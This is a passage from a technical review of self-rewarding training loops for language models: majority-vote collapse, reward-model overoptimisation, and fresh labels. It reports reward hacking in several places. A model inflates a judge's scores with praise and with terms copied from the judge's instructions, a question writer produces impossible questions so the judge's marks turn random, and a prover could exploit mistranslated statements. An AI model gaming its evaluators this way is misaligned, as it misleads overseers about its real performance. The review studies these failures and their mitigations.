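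$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. As with J-BOND's moving anchor, the penalty doesn't stop this growth, because the reference moves with the policy. With $\beta=1$, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and 93% in three rounds. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so a wrong majority answer gains probability as fast as a right one.

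Their theorem assumes that the same answer stays in the majority and that its share rises every round, and concludes that the share converges geometrically to 1. The second assumption is too weak as stated, because a share could rise every round and still level off below 1. They also derive the convergence rate from the fully optimised update, while real training takes only a partial step each round. The researchers report that both assumptions held in their tests, so the theorem may still describe the direction of training well.

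An experiment on single problems supports the idea. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding solutions to which the model gave a high average log-probability per word. In 22 cases, the model grew more confident, and its most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong. The answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one.

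Over the full DAPO set, training on majority-vote answers at first matched or exceeded training on correct answers. The vote reward then kept rising while accuracy fell, as in the experiments of Shafayat et al. He et al. tuned the sampling temperature, batch size, penalty and number of samples for five different self-rewards. Nearly every setting eventually failed, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

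The model failed in different ways depending on the reward. When the reward multiplied the probabilities of all the words in an answer, the model's answers became too brief, because every extra word lowers the product. Averaging confidence over the words removes the advantage of short answers but can reward padding, and the model filled its answers with predictable repetition. Training with majority voting or self-certainty as the reward deteriorated more slowly.

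He and colleagues also used the timing of the collapse to test how much a model would gain from training on correct answers. They recorded the step at which the vote reward agreed with the true reward less than 1% of the time. Across seven models, those that reached this step later under self-reward gained more from training on correct answers. The test needs no labels and used less than a fifth of the tokens that full training runs would have needed.

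### Why small sets of questions are safer

He and colleagues trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. The pattern held when they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using different random seeds.

They attribute this to a small set changing the model only locally. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the model's divergence from the original policy was just 0.057, and with 512 problems it was about twice that. Shafayat and colleagues suggest another reason. Once all the samples for a problem agree, they earn the same reward, so a method that compares samples within a group has nothing left to reinforce. This soon happens on every problem in a small set, but a large set keeps supplying problems on which the samples disagree.

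Correct votes don't explain why the small runs were safe. In one test, the researchers chose 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the training labels was correct, yet accuracy had improved on two separate competition sets.

Sharpening each problem separately can't explain that improvement or the severity of the collapses. If every problem converged to its original majority answer, accuracy on the training problems would end at the accuracy of the original vote, so it could not rise above that level or fall to near zero. Both results require that training on one problem affect the answers to others.

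### How wrong votes can train a model well

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) analyse that effect across a batch of questions. Each training step adds up the changes from all the questions and applies the total to one shared network. In their measurements, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output. A wrong vote therefore does little harm by itself, but it matters if many wrong votes push the network in the same direction.

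Let $G_{\text{gold}}$ be the update from correct labels and $G_{\text{mv}}$ the update from majority votes. The paper writes

$$G_{\text{mv}}=(1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}}+E_\perp$$

In this formula, $\beta$ is the share of the correct update that voting fails to deliver, and $E_\perp$ is the part that points sideways. Only the sideways part changes the direction of training. Its size relative to the correct update, $R_\perp$, satisfies

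$$R_\perp^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of questions with a wrong majority and $B$ is the number of questions in the batch. The typical size of one question's error is $s_e$, and that of its correct contribution is $s_g$. The other two terms measure how well the errors ($\rho_e$) or the correct contributions ($\rho_g$) of different questions line up.

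A larger batch averages out unrelated errors but barely reduces a shared error. Suppose 30% of the majorities are wrong, $s_e=s_g$, and $\rho_g=0.02$. If the errors are unrelated, the sideways part falls from 22% of the size of the correct update with 256 questions to 4% with 10,000. If the errors line up as well as the correct contributions do, it falls only from 35% to 30%.

To test this, the researchers applied different rewards to the same solutions from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Flipping 20% of the correct labels at random left the expected direction of the update unchanged. They then flipped the same share by a rule that penalised long correct solutions and rewarded short incorrect ones. The cosine between the new update and the correct one dropped to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction. When the rule flipped 31% of the labels, the cosine was negative. In five models from two families, the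 errors of real majority votes behaved like the random flips, and the vote's expected update pointed in the correct direction within the margin of error.

The model can improve on a question despite a wrong majority vote, because training on other questions can outweigh the error. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority, and the researchers estimated that the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. On a separate test, 66 of 134 hard problems started with a wrong majority, and 13 of these had a correct one after 20 steps. New samples from the same model would produce only about a third as many corrections by chance.

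These results concern correctness, because the comparison uses true labels, but they apply to one update at a time. The errors also shared a small common component from one step to the next, so they accumulated slightly faster than random errors would. After 20 steps, the two kinds of training had produced different models:

| Gain on the MATH-500 problems, in percentage points | Majority votes | Correct labels |
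|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer | 23.7 | 26.2 |
| Majority of 64 answers | 2.6 | 9.9 |

Training on majority votes mostly taught the model to give its existing majority answer on the first attempt. Training on correct labels improved the accuracy of the majority vote nearly four times as much. The training runs used a single model and ended long before the point where Shafayat and colleagues saw their model collapse.

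Rahman and colleagues tested wrong labels over longer runs by replacing a share of the correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answers. Small Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, while a Llama model of similar size did worse once half were wrong. But at least 30% of the labels in the Qwen runs were still correct and stayed fixed, so the model could not increase its agreement with the labels by changing them.

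### How shared parameters cause collapse

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, shows how errors can come to share a direction. In the paper's simple model, each of $N$ questions has two possible answers, and the network's preference on question $i$ is

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v$$

The number $z_i$ is the log-odds of the first answer. The parameter $u_i$ affects only question $i$, while $v$ shifts every answer in the same direction, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that shift. In a language model, $v$ could stand for a general preference for the answer 0. If the reward is a vote among three samples, the average push on a question is $F=p(1-p)(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the probability of the first answer. The push always favours the answer that the model already prefers. Training at rate $\eta$ then changes each preference at the rate

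$$\dot z_i=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all questions. The first term is slower with more questions because each one comes up less often. The second doesn't slow down, because every question trains the shared parameter.

If half the questions favour each answer, the average push starts at zero. Suppose random sampling then shifts every question slightly towards the first answer. As long as the probabilities lie between 21% and 79%, questions that already favour the first answer now push harder, and those that favour the second push back less. The shift therefore feeds itself. It stops growing once most questions are close to certain, but a large training set takes longer to reach that point. The critical number of questions is roughly

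$$N_c\simeq\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\!\big[F^\star/F(a)\big]}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the random shift, $F(a)$ is the push at the initial level of confidence $a$, and $F^\star$ is the largest possible push. Doubling the shared coupling $\lambda$ cuts the critical number to about a quarter.

In one simulation, the model initially gave its preferred answer to each question a probability of 62%, and that answer was right on 80% of the questions. The threshold was about 540 questions. Accuracy stayed near its initial level below the threshold, but above it the model gave the same answer to every question, so the reward approached its maximum while accuracy fell to chance. Training can therefore fail even when most of the starting votes are correct.

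Ding then trained a small Transformer without labels to compare the sums of two groups of three digits. One version was designed so that it could not shift all answers in the same direction, and it never collapsed. Adding a shared shift back caused collapse, which is good evidence for the mechanism in this network. Forecasts of which runs would fail, based on the untrained network, were right in 71% of cases, no more often than always predicting collapse.

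A bonus for giving the two answers equally often kept the network from always giving the same one. Accuracy still fell to chance, because the answers came to follow a pattern unrelated to the sums. Varied answers therefore don't prove that a self-rewarding loop is still learning the task.

### A guarantee about the model's own favourite answer

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most optimistic theory. The reward for an answer is the log-probability that the current model gives it. This also leads to sharpening. If each round optimises the paper's training loss exactly, it raises every probability to a fixed power greater than 1 and rescales the results to add up to 1. With a power of 2, probabilities of 60% and 40% become 69% and 31% after one round, and 84% and 16% after two.

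The theory measures the starting model by $\kappa_0$, the average over questions of 1 divided by the probability of the model's top answer. If the top answers to two questions have probabilities of 50% and 10%, $\kappa_0$ is the average of 2 and 10, or 6. After $T$ rounds with $n$ pairs of answers each, some questions may still have a top answer with a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the share of such questions is at most of the order of

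$$\frac{S+I_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}},\qquad S=c^{-1/2},\qquad I_T=\kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\,\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability that any top answer has in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top answer and the next most likely answer. The theorem requires both to be above zero and assumes the network can represent the policy that optimises the objective.

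The term $I_T$, which represents the starting model's influence, shrinks quickly with more rounds, and Fu and colleagues conclude that repetition overcomes a poor start. The definition of $c$ weakens this conclusion because it includes the starting model. As a result, $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$, and $I_T$ never exceeds $S$, even after one round. Further rounds can therefore reduce the bound by at most half.

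Even a tight bound of this kind would not show that the answers are right, because the "optimal" answer in the theorem is the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. A model that answers 0 to every question with complete certainty meets the guarantee perfectly. Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds don't aim at an external preference. Their theory describes how a model becomes confident in its answers.

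| Theory | Reward | Main assumptions | Truth or self-consistency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Majority vote | The majority answer never changes, and its share keeps rising | Self-consistency |
| Fu and colleagues | The model's own log-probability | Top answers keep a minimum probability and a clear lead, and the network can represent the best policy | Self-consistency |
| Wilson and colleagues | Majority vote | Errors on different questions don't share a direction | Truth, for a single update |
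| Ding | Majority vote | Two possible answers, evenly split starting preferences and one shared parameter | Self-consistency, with a condition for when it destroys accuracy |

### Making agreement harder to fake

Several changes delay or prevent collapse without adding correct answers to the reward. Co-Reward, a method described by He and colleagues, asks the model both the original question and a rephrased version. A solution earns one point for matching the majority answer to the original question and another for matching the majority answer to the rephrased one. This discourages answers that depend on how the question happens to be worded. It can't expose a misunderstanding that persists across both versions, and a model that always answers 0 still earns both points.

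Labels from a frozen model remove that incentive. Shafayat and colleagues stored majority votes from the original model and trained against them. A model that gives the same answer to every question is then rewarded only where that answer matches the stored vote. Training was much more stable than with changing labels, and performance was comparable. However, wrong labels never improve. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the frozen starting model were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but delivered far less of the correct update. These findings are compatible because the first concerns results after a full run and the second concerns single updates.

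Training on easier questions also helped. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of DAPO on which the original model's votes agreed most. Training remained stable for three passes and reached about the same performance as training on the whole set with correct answers. This fits Ding's theory, in which a shared shift has less effect on questions the model answers confidently. Selecting questions this way works only if the model's confident answers are mostly right, and it leaves out the hard questions, from which the model could learn the most.

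Preparing the model beforehand can have a larger effect than changing the reward. Rahman and colleagues found that majority voting did not usefully improve an instruction-trained Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They then trained the base version on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and 43,500 worked solutions showing the full reasoning, and ran the same loop. The model improved on all the tests they plotted. Training on final solutions without the full reasoning did not help. The loop itself used no correct answers, but for the earlier training the researchers had kept only worked solutions whose final answers were correct.

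## How much outside checking does a loop need, and where must it fall?

A loop needs outside checks on its current policy's answers, because those answers exploit the evaluator's current errors. It may not need many checks. A few thousand outside labels have improved several loops that generate most of their own. But even a large set of labels collected before training can miss an evaluator error that only a later policy's answers reveal.

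### Fresh labels for a reward model

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested what fresh labels add to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In each of four rounds, the latest policy (410 million parameters) answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters, standing in for a human labeller, chose the better answer of each pair. A new reward model with 70 million parameters learned from these choices, and a policy then trained against it.

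In the first round, true reward fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round it stayed positive at large distances, and the trained reward model's scores were much closer to the true ones. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained in every version of the method.

One version trained each reward model only on the latest 1,000 comparisons and restarted the policy from the same point every round. Its fourth reward model had as many labels as its first, but they compared answers from a later policy. This version also avoided the collapse, which suggests that fresh labels help even when their number stays the same. However, it had only four random seeds, while most of the others had eight.

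Pooling the labels from all the rounds worked best. Most of the benefit seems to come from having more labels, because a constant-size sample drawn from all the rounds did only slightly better than the newest labels alone. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds was no better than using the latest one. With reward models of 160 million parameters, however, using either the average or the lowest score came close to pooling by the fourth round.

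### Why old labels miss new errors

A reward model can learn that a flaw is bad only from comparisons in which exactly one answer has the flaw. If a share $p$ of the policy's answers has the flaw, a random pair of answers gives such a comparison with probability $2p(1-p)$.

Suppose the original policy produces a flawed answer once in 100,000 attempts, and the reward model always scores it highest. The table shows what 1,000 comparisons would contain after repeated best-of-16 with exact distillation.

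| Policy that wrote the answers | Share with the flaw | Useful comparisons in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.001% | 0.02 |
| After three rounds | 4% | 77 |
| After four rounds | 48% | 499 |
| After five rounds | 99.997% | 0.06 |

Before training, a developer would need about 50,000 comparisons to expect a single useful one, in which only one answer has the flaw. After three rounds, 1,000 comparisons include many useful ones. By the fifth round it is too late for this method, because both answers in nearly every pair have the flaw. Comparing new answers with older ones would again provide useful pairs.

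A better reward model may also fail to repair a policy that has already gone wrong. When Wolf and colleagues continued training from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true reward never rose above zero in the next two rounds. They attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. Starting from a blend of old and new weights helped on average but did not fix the worst runs. Restarting from the original policy each round was most reliable, but it discarded what the policy had learned.

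Each set of labels also covered only a limited range of answers. In every round, once the policy moved beyond the answers in the training data, the distribution of the reward model's scores again diverged from that of the true scores. Self-play has less of this problem because every new game produces a new result.

### Answer keys and step values

A program can check each new solution against an answer key with very little compute, so the labels always cover the model's latest solutions. STaR and ReST-EM are expert-iteration loops built on such checks. The model writes solutions to problems with known answers, a program keeps those with the right final answer, and the model trains on them before the next round. The outcome therefore directly filters the policy's training data, whereas AlphaZero's policy imitates the search even when the chosen move lost the game.

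Unlike STaR and ReST-EM, ReST-MCTS* and rStar-Math use final answers to train an evaluator of partial solutions, which a tree search needs. If 4 of 16 continuations from a step reach the correct answer, for example, the step's value is 0.25. An evaluator that scored the step at 0.8 would then learn to score it lower, just as lost games lower the score of an overrated Go position.

A step's value, like that of a Go position, depends on who continues from it. A sound step may get a low value because the model can't finish the solution, and a mistaken step may get a high one if the model often recovers from the mistake or if a later mistake cancels it.

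### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* that methods such as STaR assume a correct final answer means the reasoning was correct. Gupta and Joshi cite a figure of at least 99% for rule-based mathematics checkers, but this doesn't test the assumption, because it is the share of accepted answers that are correct, however the model reached them.

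The size of the problem depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose a share $p$ of solutions uses sound reasoning and always reaches the right answer, while the rest is flawed and reaches it by luck with probability $g$. The share of accepted solutions that are flawed is then

$$\frac{(1-p)\,g}{p+(1-p)\,g}$$

| Sound solutions before checking | Flawed share of accepted solutions, if luck succeeds 2% of the time | The same, if luck succeeds 25% of the time |
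|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 20% |
| 20% | 7% | 50% |
| 1% | 66% | 96% |

The last column corresponds to guessing on four-option questions. On very hard questions, most accepted solutions can be flawed even when flawed solutions rarely pass by luck. Search makes these flawed solutions easier to collect because it keeps generating attempts until one passes.

Repeated training can still correct this error. If the model copies the accepted solutions exactly, each round multiplies the odds that a solution is sound by $1/g$. If flawed solutions have a 2% chance of being accepted by luck, the share of sound solutions would rise from 1% to 34% after one round and 96% after two, even though two-thirds of the first round's training data was flawed. With a 25% chance, the share would take four rounds to pass 70%.

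A shortcut that reliably gives the right answer on the training problems acts as a systematic error and is much harder to remove, because $g$ is close to 1 and the odds barely change. The model may keep the shortcut until it encounters problems where the shortcut fails.

Kato and colleagues trained a separate classifier to judge solutions, using labels from only 200 problems with known answers. A small language model with half a billion parameters then wrote solutions to 100,000 unlabelled problems. They kept 2,911 solutions that the classifier accepted with high confidence and fine-tuned the model on these and the labelled problems.

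| Training | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| None | 25.2% |
| 200 labelled problems | 26.6% |
| 200 labelled problems and the 2,911 selected solutions | 30.1% |
| 3,000 labelled problems | 30.6% |

The saving in labels is real but smaller than it looks, because another 500 problems with known answers were used to decide when to stop training. The test had only 500 problems, so each accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points.

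Kato and colleagues say that the classifier relaxes the assumption about correct reasoning. But its training examples are labeled correct whenever the final answer matches, so lucky solutions are mislabeled there too. The classifier may learn to reject some of them, since they probably resemble failed solutions more than sound ones, but it would still accept a shortcut that reliably gives the right answer.

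### Tests and proofs

Program tests can also miss errors. A program that fails on 1% of inputs will pass 20 randomly chosen tests 82% of the time. With 500 tests, the chance falls below 1%. More tests won't help if none of them covers the kind of input on which the program fails, and a loop that rewards passing provides no signal to correct those failures.

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system modelled on AlphaZero, writes proofs in a formal language. A checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so it rejects faulty reasoning even when the result is correct. An accepted proof plays the same role in this loop as a won game does in AlphaZero.

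The checker can't verify that the formal statement matches the original question in meaning. Suppose the task is to find the smallest number with some property, but the translation requires only a proof that such a number exists. A correct proof of the easier statement earns full reward without answering the question. If the translator makes this mistake often, the policy can learn to exploit it.

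Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, which formal proof checkers cannot process. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained to write and verify such proofs. Training alternates between improving the verifier and using it to reward the proof writer. The verifier identifies faults in a proof, and a further check, called meta-verification, tests whether those faults are real. According to the paper, this largely eliminated invented faults. The developers then used more computation to label hard-to-judge proofs without human annotation, and trained the verifier on those labels.

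Repeated verification can add information when the verifier can recognise a fault but often misses it in a single reading. If each reading has a 30% chance of finding a gap, 16 independent readings have a 99.7% chance of finding it at least once. Repetition also produces more false alarms, which is why meta-verification matters. But if the verifier accepts a false argument every time, more readings will only repeat the mistake.

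### When the question writer exploits the judge

Some loops generate their own questions as well as answers, so the question writer can also exploit the evaluator. In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model in three roles. A generator writes questions with reference answers, a solver looks up information and answers them, and a judge marks each answer right or wrong. The generator gets the highest reward when a question's marks are evenly split between right and wrong, since this should mean the question is neither too easy nor too hard.

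When the researchers left out the judge's training, the loop worked well for two cycles. In the third, the generator began to write extremely hard or impossible questions, far beyond what the judge could mark reliably. The judge's marks became almost random, and the solver stopped improving.

The reward explains this behaviour, because it is the entropy of the marks, a measure of how evenly they are split. If the solver gets a question right 80% of the time, accurate marks have an entropy of 0.72 bits, while random marks have 1 bit, the maximum. The generator could therefore increase its reward by learning which questions make the judge's marks random.

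The question writer in J-Zero, the loop from Chu and colleagues, has a similar incentive to write impossible tasks.

Sun and colleagues found that training the judge on the loop's own questions and answers greatly reduced the exploitation and let the solver improve for longer. According to the paper, the reference marks for this training were bootstrapped from the judge's own earlier scores. The judge's accuracy on a separate set of real questions still rose in every round. The search tool may have helped, since it let the judge look up facts in a copy of Wikipedia that training could not alter.

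Progress later levelled off. In the third round, the researchers added a small set of real questions with answers marked right or wrong. The set was 1% of the size of the training set for Search-R1, a search agent trained on human-written questions. The solver's accuracy rose further than with self-generated data alone.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the judge's ability limits the whole loop. This is plausible, but all three roles share the same weights, so training the judge on real questions paired with correct answers also exposes the solver to those answers. Some of the gain may therefore have come from new knowledge instead of better judging. Giving the judge separate weights would have made it possible to distinguish the two explanations.

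### R-Zero and its guided successor

R-Zero trains a question writer (the Challenger) and a Solver from the same base model, with no human questions or answers. The majority answer among the Solver's attempts becomes the label. If a share $\hat p$ of the attempts agrees with that label, the Challenger's reward, apart from a penalty for repeating questions, is

$$1-2\,\big|\hat p-\tfrac12\big|$$

The Challenger earns a reward of 1 for a question on which half of the Solver's attempts agree, but only 0.4 for one on which 80% agree. It therefore learns to find questions with narrow majorities, and the Solver then trains on the majority answer as if it were correct. These labels tend to become less accurate as the questions get harder, unless the Solver improves just as fast.

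*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces R-Few, which adds a small set of human examples to this loop. The Challenger is given up to five of these examples before it generates a question, and the Solver trains on both the human and the generated questions. R-Few also selects questions of medium difficulty for the Solver. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning.

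| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with about 2,300 human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with about 11,600 human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE, a loop that takes its answers from documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner, trained on 232,000 human examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The larger model did as well with 5% of the human data as with all of it, but the smaller model scored 3.6 points higher with the full set. R-Zero alone accounted for most of the gain over the untrained models.

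The human examples also changed the questions. In R-Zero, a measure of variety in the questions' wording fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 training steps. It later rose only because the questions had become extremely long, and longer texts contain more distinct word pairs. R-Few's questions became harder while their length and variety stayed steady.

It isn't clear which use of the human examples mattered most. Yu, Liang and colleagues tested R-Few without Challenger training, without the Challenger's preparatory fine-tuning and without selection by difficulty, and each omission lowered the scores. These tests don't separate the effect of showing the Challenger human questions from the effect of giving the Solver correct answers. The questions keep the loop on sensible problems, much as hand-written positions did for KataGo, but only the answers can contradict a wrong vote.

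### Labels on easy problems

People can label easy problems more cheaply than hard ones. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether labelling only the easy ones is enough. Its experiment with a method called EasyRL used 2,000 easy mathematics problems with answers and 18,000 harder ones without. The model first trains on the labelled problems. It then answers each of the others twice and, if the two answers agree, uses that answer as the label. For some problems where the answers disagree, it reviews them and chooses one. It leaves the most uncertain problems for later. The original 2,000 problems stay in the training data in every round.

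The model's labels on the hard problems became more accurate over three rounds. This is direct evidence that the loop improved where it had no outside labels, unlike majority-vote loops that collapse. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6 | 38.5 |
| The 2,000 easy labels only | 35.7 | 43.3 |
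| A method without labels | 38.5 | 44.3 |
| EasyRL after three rounds | 40.3 | 50.6 |
| Correct labels on all 20,000 problems | 39.5 | 49.5 |

EasyRL's lead over full labelling is too small to rely on. One of the five benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so two more correct answers there would raise the average by 1.3 points. The larger model's score on that benchmark rose from 13.3% to 26.7% between the second and third rounds, a difference of four problems. Still, the comparison shows that easy labels recovered most of the benefit of labelling everything, at least over three rounds.

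When the researchers trained on the hard problems without selecting labels, average accuracy over mathematics and science fell by 5.3 points for the smaller model and 3.9 for the larger one. But agreement between two attempts can't expose an error that the model makes consistently. The easy problems can expose such an error only if it also affects them. A mistaken rule about fractions would probably affect them, but a misunderstanding of a theorem that appears only in olympiad problems would not.

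### Does checking in one field help in another?

The easy-label result concerns harder problems in the same subject, but developers would also like to use checkable tasks to keep a judge accurate on essays, advice and other work that no program can check.

Kimi K2, an open language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, judges its own open-ended answers, and its developers keep updating the judge on tasks with checkable results. These updates can improve its judgement of open-ended answers if both kinds of task require the same skills, such as noticing a contradiction or an unsupported claim. They would do little to correct errors of taste or tone, which checkable tasks rarely reveal. The judge could also become stricter about mathematics while still giving higher scores to confident prose.

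*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) combines the two kinds of evaluation in one training run. Its model predicts how a computer environment, such as a terminal or a web browser, will respond to an action. A language model judge scores each prediction on five criteria, including accuracy and consistency. During training, the predicting model learned to raise its scores by adding praise to its predictions, such as statements that an operation had succeeded and every field was correct. It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions.

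The developers made three changes. For some of the data, a program checks the prediction and gives full or no reward, which counts for a tenth of the combined score. The judge's instructions now separate content that must match exactly from content that may vary, so praise earns nothing where an exact match is required. Finally, a strict extraction step removes the model's reasoning and passes only the prediction to the judge.

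The weight of one tenth may be too small to deter exploitation by itself. Both scores have a maximum of 25. If the developers add them with weights of 0.9 for the judge and 0.1 for the program, failing the program's check lowers the total by 2.5 points, while praise that raises the judge's score by 3 points adds 2.7. Exploitation would still raise the total slightly, even on the predictions that the program checks. In the GSM8K experiment, true answers on 10% of prompts prevented collapse, but the logarithmic reward penalized each failed check far more heavily. Whether an anchor works therefore depends on the size of the penalty as well as the share of answers checked.

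The paper describes the program's check as a stable anchor against exploitation, but the developers introduced it along with the other two changes, and the paper gives no figure for its separate effect. The check can't test whether the judge became more accurate on predictions that only the judge scores. Less praise in those predictions would be consistent with the check having improved the judge's accuracy there, but the stricter instructions and extraction could also have caused it.

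Yu, Liang and colleagues measured how far human examples from one subject help in others by running R-Few with examples from a single subject at a time. They tested the model across the categories of MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark of academic questions. Examples usually helped most in their own subject. Mathematics was the most useful subject, and the links between mathematics and physics and between business and economics were strong. Human examples therefore seem to carry over best between subjects that share methods, so developers may need separate checks for each distant field.

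EasyRL trained its models only on mathematics, but they also improved on GPQA, a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The larger Qwen model rose from 24.1% to 30.6%, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters from 18.5% to 27.2%, and the smaller Qwen model from 1.5% to 19.4%, the largest gain. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and only the larger Qwen model finished clearly above that. The smaller Qwen model probably improved more by learning to answer in the required form than by learning science.

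The improvement could be measured because these science questions have fixed answers. The tests measure how well the policy answers questions, not how accurately it judges answers. Yu, Zhang and colleagues leave open-ended tasks such as creative writing to future work. To test transfer to such tasks, researchers would have to train a judge only on checkable tasks, optimise a policy against it on open-ended ones, and have people rate the policy's new answers in every round.
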